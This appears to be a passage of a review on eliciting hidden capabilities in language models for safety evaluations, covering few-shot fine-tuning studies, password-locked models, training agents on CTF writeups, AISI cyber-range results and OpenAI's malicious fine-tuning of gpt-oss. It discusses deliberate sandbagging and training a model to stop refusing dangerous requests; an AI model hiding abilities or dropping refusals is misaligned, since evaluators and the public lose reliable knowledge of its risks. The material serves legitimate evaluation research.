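Other studies train ordinary models on small, carefully chosen sets of examples. These models have no deliberately hidden abilities, so the results are better evidence about abilities that a model has never had occasion to show. The results depend heavily on who wrote the examples.

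In the first well-known case, people wrote nearly all of the demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a raw 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples of good answers to requests. They took 750 from web forums and how-to sites, wrote 200 themselves in a deliberately uniform tone, and adapted 50 from an existing collection. Human judges rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and generally preferred them to those of a model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. Adding 30 hand-written conversations made the model much better at sustaining a dialogue.

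Quality mattered more than quantity. In a test on a smaller model, carefully filtering 2,000 forum answers raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more answers of the same kind might not help. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what form its answers should take. But their judges rated helpfulness, which depends a lot on form, so the experiment doesn't show that 200 expert answers would bring out a model's skill in virology.

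By 2025, researchers were asking the same question about hard problems, using demonstrations written by models instead of people. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They chose 1,000 for quality, variety and difficulty, mostly questions that two smaller models couldn't answer. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on these took 26 minutes. It raised the model's score from 27% to 50% on a 30-problem high-school mathematics competition, and from 49% to 57% on a set of doctoral-level science questions.

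The choice of examples made a large difference. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random, or only for length or variety, gave results about 30% worse on average in the competition than training on the chosen 1,000, while training on all 59,029 was hardly better. These results don't show that 1,000 examples are enough, because Muennighoff and colleagues also report that a model of the same size reached 73% after DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples from its own, more capable model. They left open whether 1,000 examples could match that. An evaluator who had stopped at 1,000 and called 50% the model's limit would have given far too low an estimate.

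Many of the original questions came with human solutions, including handwritten ones for 182 problems from Stanford's statistics doctoral exams. The team trained on Gemini's reasoning instead, although a grader found only 53.6% of the final thousand examples correct. Machine-written reasoning has since become normal. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes this set and three others like it as curated, machine-generated traces.

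*Hint Tuning* (2026) has the model write its own examples. These worked much better than examples by a stronger model, whose notation and level of detail the trained model would first have had to adopt. Gains levelled off beyond about 1,000 examples. With one small model, 200 examples from the *s1* set gave the same competition score as 500, but that model could already reason at length, so it had less to gain than a raw one.

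### What counts as a good demonstration

These results seem to contradict the password experiments, where a weaker model's faulty solutions held the score down. In *s1*, almost half the solutions were wrong and the training still worked well. The wrong model-written solutions that Du and colleagues tried did no harm either.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared training small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on correct solutions written by people and on solutions written by a larger model, grouped by whether the final answer was right. A model with 2 billion parameters solved at most 17% of a set of mathematics problems after training on the human solutions, and up to 23% after training on the larger model's. Even the larger model's solutions with wrong final answers led to better results than the human ones. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions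 also helped. There were thousands of human solutions, so a shortage of examples can't explain the worse results.

Many solutions with a wrong final answer contain mostly sound steps, which would explain why a model can learn from them. Solutions written by a weaker model, such as Llama 7B, are likely to contain worse reasoning throughout. This suggests that reviewers should look at how an expert gets to the answer, and shouldn't reject good reasoning for one arithmetic slip.

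This tolerance has a limit. Chandra and colleagues also used a number puzzle that their models could hardly solve before training. Three models scored between 34% and 38% after training on correct solutions, and between 16% and 21% after training on wrong ones. Correct examples seem to matter more when the model has little existing ability, which is also when an evaluator most needs an expert.

Demonstrations can also do harm if they leave out the reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and it may stop doing so if it is trained on answers alone. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines this loss in small models, mainly with a set of chemistry questions. Taylor and colleagues raise a related concern, that solutions in another model's style could disrupt the way a reasoning model thinks. Solutions in an expert's style could presumably do the same. An evaluator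 should therefore test the model on tasks it could already do, both before and after training, and compare the scores.

### Unlocking an ability and teaching one

The password experiments and the auditing game suggest that one demonstration can be enough, while DeepSeek's 800,000 examples suggest that even 1,000 may be too few. The difference probably has to do with how much of the ability the model has already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. They add up how much a model learns from its training examples that is also useful on new ones:

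EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

EDL stands for excess description length, and the sum runs over all the training examples. ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before training on it, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. If the model learns nothing that carries over to new examples, such as when the answers are random, the EDL is about zero, however long the training lasts.

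A made-up example shows how EDL separates the two cases. Suppose two models have the same score before training and the same score after it, and each model's surprise at a correct answer falls from 10 bits to 2 during training. The first model already has the ability and only has to learn what the evaluator wants. Its surprise falls to 2 bits after one example, so its EDL is 8 bits, and further examples add nothing. The second model has to learn the subject. Its surprise falls evenly over a hundred examples, so its EDL is about 400 bits.

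Donoway and colleagues illustrate why a single example can do so much with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". If a model can give all three answers, one example is enough to show which kind is wanted. A task with many separate parts takes more examples to teach. If it involves 100 concepts and each example covers one at random, covering them all takes about 520 examples on average, because many of the later examples repeat concepts already covered. Until then, the model keeps failing wherever a missing concept comes up.

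An expert can do better than chance by choosing which concepts to cover, and could in principle need only 100 examples. This gives commissioned demonstrations an advantage over material that happens to be available, but only if somebody plans the set in advance. These models of learning are simplified, because a real network may need several examples of one concept or learn another without any.

The pattern also appears in real models. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to several model families and to tasks that include arithmetic, reading and science questions. Where a model already had an ability, a single example often unlocked much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result. Adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen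 weights, out of the billions that such models usually have, could recover up to half of the gain from fine-tuning, and a change that small can add little new knowledge.

An evaluator could use this by training the model on increasing numbers of demonstrations and tracking its score. A jump after the first few, followed by a plateau, suggests that the model already had the ability, while a slow and lasting climb suggests that the demonstrations taught it. But the first jump may come only from learning the answer format, as Donoway and colleagues warn, and the real ability may start to grow later. An evaluator who stops at the first plateau could miss that growth. An average score can also hide progress. If a new skill matters in only 2% of the questions, mastering it will barely change the average, even if those are the questions an attacker would care about.

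When fine-tuning fails to bring out a skill, the result is still hard to interpret. Du and colleagues found that 20 model-written solutions were enough to get a base model with 32 billion parameters to reason at length, and it then beat a specialised mathematics model more than twice its size. The same kind of training didn't help models from the same family with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smaller models may have lacked the ability, or they may have needed more examples or different ones. With a password-locked model, the researchers could have checked by entering the password, but an evaluator testing a new model for dangerous skills has no such check.

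The main reason for caution about the finding that one demonstration is enough is that it comes from models that researchers knew to have the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained theirs on good answers to the same kinds of problem as part of the locking. They acknowledge that this may have made the hidden ability easier to bring out than it would be in a model without such training, which might need many more examples. They consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary failures to get the best out of a model.

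The tasks were also harmless and mostly had answers that a computer could check. Planning an experiment over several weeks is different, because a model may know all the relevant facts and still lack the judgement to combine them. A demonstration might get the model to use those facts immediately without teaching it that judgement. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could write ideal demonstrations for open-ended work such as research.

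None of these experiments used solutions by working virologists, chemists or penetration testers. Most of the demonstrations came from models or answer keys. In the two direct comparisons, both in mathematics, human-written solutions did worse, though a specialist's knowledge may matter more in virology.

How an evaluator should use a fixed number of demonstrations depends on whether they need to unlock an ability the model already has or teach it something new. When Du and colleagues replaced 50 different problems with ten problems solved five times each, the model learned to reason just as well. A handful of excellent solutions to a few typical problems may therefore be enough to unlock an ability, and a second expert's time might be better spent checking those solutions than writing more. But if the model has to learn something new, writing five solutions to one problem leaves four other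 problems uncovered, and the number of demonstrations experts can supply becomes a real constraint.

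## Training on hackers' published solutions

Unlike biology and chemistry, computer security has a large, free stock of worked solutions by skilled people. After a CTF contest, when explaining a trick no longer helps a rival, competitors often publish writeups of the challenges they solved. The website CTFtime collects thousands of these writeups.

A flag also confirms that a solution worked, because the string is practically impossible to guess and a program can check it instantly. A virologist's account of a successful cell culture has no equivalent, so a reviewer has to trust the author or repeat the work. But a correct flag doesn't show that the explanation is sound, since a competitor who stumbled on the answer after six hours gets the same string as one who understood the problem.

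### What writeups leave out

A writeup of the beginner's puzzle `synt{ebgngr_zr}` might consist of only the flag and the word "ROT13" (a shift of 13 letters), because other competitors would need nothing more. Many writeups are more detailed. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* that competitors often mention dead ends. Still, writeups contain far more successful attack paths than failed ones.

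Writeups also often omit the task description or the files that came with the challenge, and organisers rarely keep the contest servers running, so readers usually can't rerun the commands to see what they printed. Quality varies widely too. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues found in *Cyber-Zero* (2025) that many entries on CTFtime were little more than links to other websites or abandoned code repositories.

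### Acting out the missing parts

Cyber-Zero turns writeups into trajectories without the original servers. To prepare the writeups, Zhuo and colleagues at Amazon removed web addresses, dropped writeups shorter than 1,000 characters, and had the AI model DeepSeek-V3 reconstruct missing task descriptions and pick out the flags. They kept only writeups with a flag they could verify, and excluded every competition that their tests drew on. This left 6,188 writeups on 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions held between 2017 and 2025.

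Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 then acted out each solution. The first copy played the competitor and had to explain its reasoning before every command. It received the task description and a list of files, but not the writeup or the flag. The second played the competitor's computer and had the writeup and the flag. It made up a plausible result for each command and could add a short hint if the first copy got stuck. The first copy struggled to reach the flag without these hints. Its instructions also told it to make mistakes on purpose and take at least ten steps.

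The team ran three simulations per writeup, about 18,600 in all. It discarded those that missed the flag, broke the required format, didn't match the writeup or ran too long, and trained on the remaining 9,464.

The made-up results are sometimes inconsistent. In one published example, the simulated computer lists a file as 785 bytes long and then prints well over a thousand characters from it. It also prints the results of arithmetic on numbers of about 150 digits, which a language model can hardly get right without running a program. A flag at the end of such a session is weaker proof than one from a real session, because the model simulating the computer had the flag from the start.

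### How much the training helped

Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on these trajectories, mainly three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. They tested each model on 323 challenges from three public collections, allowing one attempt of up to 40 steps per challenge.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 high-school challenges) | 41.8% → 64.8% | 60.4% → 73.6% | 65.9% → 82.4% |
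| NYU CTF Bench (192 university challenges) | 1.6% → 6.3% | 2.6% → 9.9% | 4.7% → 13.5% |
| Cybench (40 professional challenges) | 5.0% → 10.0% | 12.5% → 20.0% | 5.0% → 17.5% |
| All 323 challenges | 13.3% → 23.2% | 20.1% → 29.1% | 22.0% → 33.4% |

The largest model solved 108 challenges instead of 71, an overall gain of 11.4 percentage points. On Cybench, it solved seven instead of two, which is a large relative gain but only five more challenges.

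He and colleagues give the overall gain as 13.1 points. *Cyber-Zero* reports that figure in its abstract and main results, but 11.4 in its conclusion. Both figures use the same trained score of 33.4%, but the untrained model's score is 20.3% for the first and 22.0% for the second.

The cause is probably a wrong denominator. InterCode-CTF originally had 100 challenges, but the team left out nine that no longer worked. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scores 60.0% in the main results and 65.9% in the team's next paper, which correspond to 60 solved challenges out of 100 and out of 91. The trained score of 82.4% corresponds to 75 out of 91, so both scores should be out of 91, and 11.4 is the fairer figure. The untrained scores of the 14-billion model differ in the same way. Those of the 8-billion model also differ, but this explanation doesn't fit them. The table above uses the scores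 based on 91 challenges.

### Security skill or better habits

Some of the gain has little to do with security. Untrained models often got stuck repeating the same command. The smallest Qwen3 model repeated a command at least three times in a row in 46% of its runs before training and 19% after. For the largest, the rate fell from 17% to 7%. By METR's criterion, these failures are closer to spurious than real, because someone who knows nothing about hacking can see that the agent is stuck.

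The biggest improvement in the study has a similar explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to repair software solved none of the 323 challenges, because it couldn't follow the instructions for the new task. After training on the simulated trajectories, it solved 16.7%, almost the same as a general-purpose model of that size with the same training. Its initial score of zero can't show whether skill at repairing software carries over to hacking, because the model never got far enough to use whatever skill it had. Zhuo and colleagues, however, take the poor scores of software-repair models as a sign that it doesn't.

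Repeated attempts can help show whether training improved a model's ability or only its reliability. If the untrained model could already solve a challenge but did so only occasionally, several attempts should bring its score close to the trained model's. On the university challenges, in a test that allowed some randomness in the answers, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% in a single attempt. The untrained version solved 2.0% with one attempt and 3.0% with two, and it was still behind after five. Five attempts are not many, but this suggests that training did more than make the model consistent.

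The sessions also had to resemble real work. For comparison, Zhuo and colleagues had a model write each session in one pass instead of having two models take turns. These sessions were shorter and more direct, with few errors, and training on them made the models worse. The 14-billion-parameter model dropped from 60.4% to 34.1% on the high-school challenges and got stuck in loops five times as often. This supports the advice to leave dead ends in, though the sessions' shorter length may also have contributed. They didn't train on the raw writeups, so the result doesn't show how well those would have worked.

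### CTF-Dojo: fewer trajectories on real machines

The same team then used far fewer trajectories but ran the challenges on working computers. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues started from an archive of old challenges that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. Preparing one to run again can take an experienced person up to an hour. The team automated this work and got 650 of 658 challenges running reliably, each in its own isolated environment.

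DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder then attempted the challenges, six times each. Here the commands actually ran, so a correct flag meant that the model had found it. The two models produced 1,006 successful trajectories. After removing duplicates and keeping at most two per challenge, the team had 486 trajectories from 274 challenges.

The team used writeups as hints. It collected 8,361 from CTFtime but could match only 252 to its challenges, covering 150 of the 658. It removed the flags and put a matching writeup in the prompt, telling the model to treat it as inspiration and not refer to it. It then deleted the writeup from the trajectory, and two of the researchers read a fifth of the trajectories to check that no paraphrase of it remained. The trajectories used for training therefore showed challenges being solved apparently without help.

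Across six models, the hints raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. Only 150 challenges had a writeup, so the extra 49 equal about a third of those where a hint was possible.

Both projects trained the same three Qwen3 models and tested them on the same 323 challenges, so their results are easy to compare.

| Qwen3 model | Solved without training | After 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories | After 9,464 Cyber-Zero trajectories |
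|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 43 | 61 | 75 |
| 14 billion | 65 | 83 | 94 |
| 32 billion | 71 | 103 | 108 |

With nearly twenty times as much training data, the largest model solved five more challenges. The smaller models benefited much more from the larger set. CTF-Dojo may have been more data-efficient because its trajectories contain real output from commands that were actually run, but the projects also differed in their choice of challenges and in the models that wrote the trajectories.

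One demonstration was often enough in the password experiments, but neither of these sets produced gains that quickly. With 100 CTF-Dojo trajectories, the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than without training. With a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, it did slightly worse on the high-school test than before training. The largest model improved almost in a straight line up to all 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories. Following Donoway and colleagues' reasoning, such gradual improvement suggests that the training taught the models something new, although noisy examples could also slow the unlocking of an existing skill.

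More solutions to the same challenge also helped. Going from one simulation per writeup to three raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the university challenges from 5.7% to 9.9%. In mathematics, Du and colleagues had found that repeated solutions were as good as new problems. Here the team added solutions without adding challenges, so the result doesn't show whether an expert's time is better spent on new challenges or on more solutions to existing ones.

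The total of 486 trajectories is encouraging for evaluators, because people could write that many. Security professionals are expensive, but most of the trajectories take only five to fifteen steps.

### What the people contributed

Neither project trained a model on text written by a hacker. DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-Coder wrote all the reasoning and chose every command. Humans contributed indirectly, and in a different way in each project.

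Cyber-Zero based every trajectory on a writeup, which supplied the challenge and the information the simulated computer needed to respond and give hints. CTF-Dojo used challenges that people had built, but at least 124 of the 274 solved challenges had no matching writeup. The models solved those on their own, and the flag confirmed each solution.

Changing details of the environment, such as file locations and port numbers, also helped the models solve more challenges, partly because a new version sometimes fixed a faulty setup. With four attempts per challenge, the changes raised the number DeepSeek-V3 solved from 156 to 217. In a separate comparison, writeups raised it from about 200 to about 223. The starting points differ, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but these simple changes seem to have helped DeepSeek-V3 at least as much as the writeups did. For Qwen3-Coder, the writeups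 helped somewhat more.

Zhuo and colleagues nevertheless call writeups crucial for training, particularly when weak models generate the data, because hints produce more successful trajectories. But they did not compare a model trained on trajectories made with writeups to one trained on an equal number made without them, so they did not show what the human solutions add to the final score.

There is slight evidence that the trained model benefited from the human writeups. In the password experiments, training on a weaker model's solutions often limited the trained model's performance. Here, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did better than its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, which has about twenty times as many parameters. Qwen3 solved 108 challenges after Cyber-Zero training, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 98. DeepSeek-V3 had hints from people's writeups when it produced the training data but not when it took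 the test, so the demonstrations were better than its usual work. However, keeping only the successful attempts would also make the demonstrations better, and probably explains part of the result.

### Walkthroughs and recorded sessions

Other projects have used material closer to a professional's work. For CIPHER, a 2024 system, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 writeups from Hack The Box, a training platform where users break into practice machines. According to He and colleagues, CIPHER matched Llama 3 70B, a general model ten times its size. Comparing it with a different model doesn't isolate the effect of the writeups, since CIPHER's base model may have been strong for its size.

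xOffense, from 2025, is a system that uses several agents built on the 32-billion Qwen3. Its developers fine-tuned the model on penetration-testing data, and He and colleagues report that it completed 73% of AutoPenBench, a set of 33 tasks, a third of which use real software flaws. This score reflects the teamwork between agents as well as the training.

He and colleagues also mention earlier work in which people labelled trajectories by hand, at considerable cost. The more recent training projects among the 81 papers in their survey mostly rely on reinforcement learning. They describe a shift from imitating expert demonstrations to learning from reward, and say that this lets agents find attack strategies nobody had documented. Security suits reinforcement learning unusually well because the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge provides the reward. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning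 with these challenges when it fine-tuned gpt-oss.

Demonstrations could also come from recording hackers at work. A recording of someone's terminal captures the real commands and output and every failed attempt, all of which writeups tend to lose. In the beginner's puzzle, it would include the failed decoding and its error message, but not the thought about the curly braces, because the solver never typed it. To get that reasoning, someone would have to ask the solver to think aloud or have a model guess it afterwards. Penetration testers' reports to clients have the opposite problem, since they explain what is wrong and how to fix it, but testers have little reason to include their false leads.

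### When the answers are already public

Writeups are useful because they are public, but this also makes the tests less trustworthy. The three collections used here come from public contests, and competitors published their solutions to those as well. An evaluator who trains on writeups from CTFtime and tests on old CTF challenges can easily end up training on the answers.

Cyber-Zero left out of its training data all the competitions that the tests drew on. CTF-Dojo removed three challenges that were also in the tests. Leaving out whole competitions is safer, because the same organisers often write several challenges in a similar style. He and colleagues warn that if training and test challenges come from overlapping events, a higher score may reflect familiarity with the format instead of a general skill.

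These precautions don't cover a model's earlier training, which uses huge amounts of web text that may well include writeups of the test challenges. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning removes part of this problem, since both versions were trained on the same web pages. But a model fine-tuned to work steadily through a challenge may get further with a solution it has partly memorized.

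Memorised solutions can raise success rates substantially. The survey by He and colleagues describes CTFusion, a 2026 study that ran the same agents on a fixed set of old challenges and in live competitions, where no writeups existed yet. The researchers found 71 cases of memorisation, and removing them lowered the average success rate. The survey gives the drop both as 29% and as 29 percentage points. For an agent that seemed to solve half the challenges, a 29% drop would leave a success rate of about 36%, while a drop of 29 percentage points would leave 21%.

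Live contests avoid the problem of a model having seen the answers in training, but each one works only once. Evaluators can reuse a private test they build themselves as long as nobody publishes a solution. Such a test is also better for measuring the effect of training on writeups, because a higher score can't come from having seen the answers.

### Where cyber ability stands

The models in these two projects are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. Hack The Box held a contest between AI and human teams in April 2025. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, but people did far better on the last, multi-step ones.

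A year later, in April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to test models. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. That month AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to solve a reverse-engineering problem that could take a human expert about twelve hours, according to Digital Today. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code.

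On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that experts had spent five months building the range and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a company's well-protected network, and its builders did not plant a way in. The model's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research department's systems.

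Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that both models did original security research during their runs, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools.

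The test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without a password. The network was also small and had no real users. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, and expects that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

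Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on writeups, and these models are only months behind the leading ones in cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier that year, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

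Training the best models on a collection of CTF writeups is unlikely to reveal much. They have probably read most of the public ones already, and they can practise on any number of challenges without a human example because the flag confirms whether a solution worked. Clymer's condition for an upper bound, that people can match the model's own actions, is also hard to guarantee for a model that devises new techniques during a fifteen-hour run.

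Human solutions are still useful for tasks that models fail completely. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, describes tests on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any at the highest level, Elite. An expert who can solve an Elite challenge could supply the successful attempt that RL needs.

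A few worked solutions for a similar network might also have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the skill for Zero Energy or was close to having it. But Zero Energy's builders had left no known route into it, so an expert would have had to break in before writing a solution.

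## One developer's campaign: OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, two language models with weights that anyone can download. A developer can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Before the release, OpenAI therefore simulated an attacker by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security, and then tested it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, called malicious fine-tuning.

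OpenAI used specialists' knowledge in this training, but neither of its two reports on the campaign mentions experts writing worked solutions for the model to imitate. The case mostly shows what a well-funded developer does instead.

### The assumed attacker

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level in its Preparedness Framework, and whether releasing the model would add much to what other open models could already do. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

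The imagined attacker has technical skill, good RL software, and at least a million dollars for computing, and can collect training data in the relevant field, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To be on the safe side, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own best RL methods. They express the budget only in computing time and give no figure for what the attacker could spend on virologists or hackers.

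In Clymer's terms, this is human-bounding elicitation, which aims to estimate what people could get out of the model. The study doesn't cover actors with more resources than OpenAI's attacker. In its review of the study, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

The team mainly compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High too. The team also compared it with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The team did not fine-tune these three, so it underestimated their worst case. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the safer error.

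### Biology: refusals, browsing and a gap

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, with little loss of general ability. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on biology tasks, letting it search the web as it worked. The tasks came from public collections, OpenAI's internal collections, work with outside biosecurity specialists, and another AI model.

Most of the material that Wallace and colleagues list is questions and tasks, which RL can use without worked solutions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls this material "in-domain human expert data", which makes it sound like a set of expert demonstrations.

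Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The largest rise was on questions requiring long written answers about biological threats. The release version scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to ending the refusals and to browsing, neither of which requires an expert to show the model how to reason.

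The trained model was still mostly behind o3. On OpenAI's four internal tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve scores further on the two tests where the team tried it.

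One experiment gave indirect evidence on whether an attacker could gain more by teaching the model additional biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological text. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the same training not to refuse requests, the two models did about equally well on biology. The team took this as a sign that an attacker wouldn't make quick gains by training gpt-oss on the missing text, but it didn't try this and lists the possibility among the study's limitations.

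Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss fell furthest short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. To get more training material for this task, the team had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, rather than asking biologists to write examples. It then trained gpt-oss to find the errors.

Suppose a published PCR protocol heats the tube to 95°C to separate the two strands of DNA. o3 changes 95 to 59, and gpt-oss has to work out what is wrong. Grading is easy because the inserted error is the answer, so nobody has to write a solution. Planting an error is also far easier than finding one, so it matters little that o3 was worse than experts at finding them. A developer can make thousands of these exercises in a day.

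The altered protocols are probably a poor substitute for experience, though. They contain only errors that o3 generated, and those errors are all in the text. In the earlier example of the missing band on the gel, the written protocol was fine, but the nucleotides had spoiled in the freezer. Altered protocols give little practice with faults like that. They also don't show the order in which an experienced technician would check possible causes.

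After this training, gpt-oss still did worse than experts at finding errors. It may have lacked the skill, or the exercises may have been the wrong kind of training. o3, a stronger model, also fell short of the experts, which supports the first explanation. To tell which is right, OpenAI would have had to train a copy of the model on biologists' own troubleshooting, and it reports no such attempt. It did pay biologists to write new protocols, but for a test called TroubleshootingBench, not for training.

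The gap matters because OpenAI cites two reasons the trained model stayed below High in biology: its results on complex protocol problems and its inability to process images. If better training data had closed the gap, the case for releasing the model would have been weaker.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its methods before it ran the final experiments. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, with preliminary results from o4-mini, and a detailed description of the training data. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. Seven of the 17 were about elicitation, six were about additional tests, one was about a safeguard and three asked for information.

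OpenAI had limited the reviewers' recommendations in advance to ones that concerned elicitation or testing, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. In that time, a company would struggle to find suitable biologists, agree terms, have them write several hundred worked solutions and get other biologists to check these. METR doesn't say that the rule stopped it from proposing such work, but a reviewer who wanted new expert-written solutions would have had little reason to ask for them.

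In one of its urgent recommendations, METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune on biology material more like ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find what went wrong in a published laboratory protocol. OpenAI responded with protocols into which o3 had inserted errors, and METR counted the recommendation as carried out.

METR reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the numbers in METR's table add up to 8. The ninth is probably the urgent request for clear criteria for High, which METR classed as only partly addressed. Across all reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered urgent.

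METR's request for criteria led to the main disagreement. METR asked which expert baselines a model would have to beat for OpenAI to class it as High, and why. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, how it had chosen them or how the pre-registration worked.

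METR pressed the point because the older o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If a model has to beat the experts on all four to count as High, ProtocolQA may decide the classification; otherwise, a good score on another test might be enough. Outsiders can't tell which rule OpenAI used, so they can't tell how much it matters that model-written exercises were used to train this skill. OpenAI did reject a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, saying that no other test gave the same signal.

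The review was not fully independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Security: little gain from 264 challenges

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model with RL on 264 CTF challenges that were high-school level, university level or not sorted by level. It kept the professional challenges for the final test and used Cybench to decide when to stop training. The model worked in a terminal and could also browse the web.

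The model could browse the web, where competitors had published solutions to these contests. The team had o3 search for every website with writeups or source code for the challenges, then blocked the sites it found and any page that contained the correct flag. This was sensible, since a model that copies a flag from a website learns nothing about security. But OpenAI could also have turned the writeups into demonstrations, as Zhuo and colleagues did, and it reports no attempt to do so.

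After the training, scores on the professional challenges were slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance, and they remained about three points below o3's. The original model had never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help either. The model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and what it found there advanced the task only 4% of the time.

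The harder tests were five cyber ranges, in which the model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model succeeded on any of them without hints. OpenAI's paper by Wallace and colleagues implies that some attempts with hints succeeded, but the company's model card reports that none did.

Wallace and colleagues read the failures and found that most had little to do with security. The model started commands that ran too long, mishandled its tools, dropped promising approaches, and guessed the flag instead of continuing to work. They weren't surprised that security training hadn't fixed these problems, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent.

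That explanation is plausible, but an expert's trajectory could correct some of the habits, such as giving up too soon. An RL run rewards persistence only in attempts where it leads to success, so the model may need many attempts to learn to persist.

The team also estimated how far simple repetition could take an attacker. It fitted the model's results on the professional challenges to this curve:

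pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a hypothetical p of 5% would need about 27 of them to reach a pass@k of 75%. If α is 0.5, the same model would need about 730.

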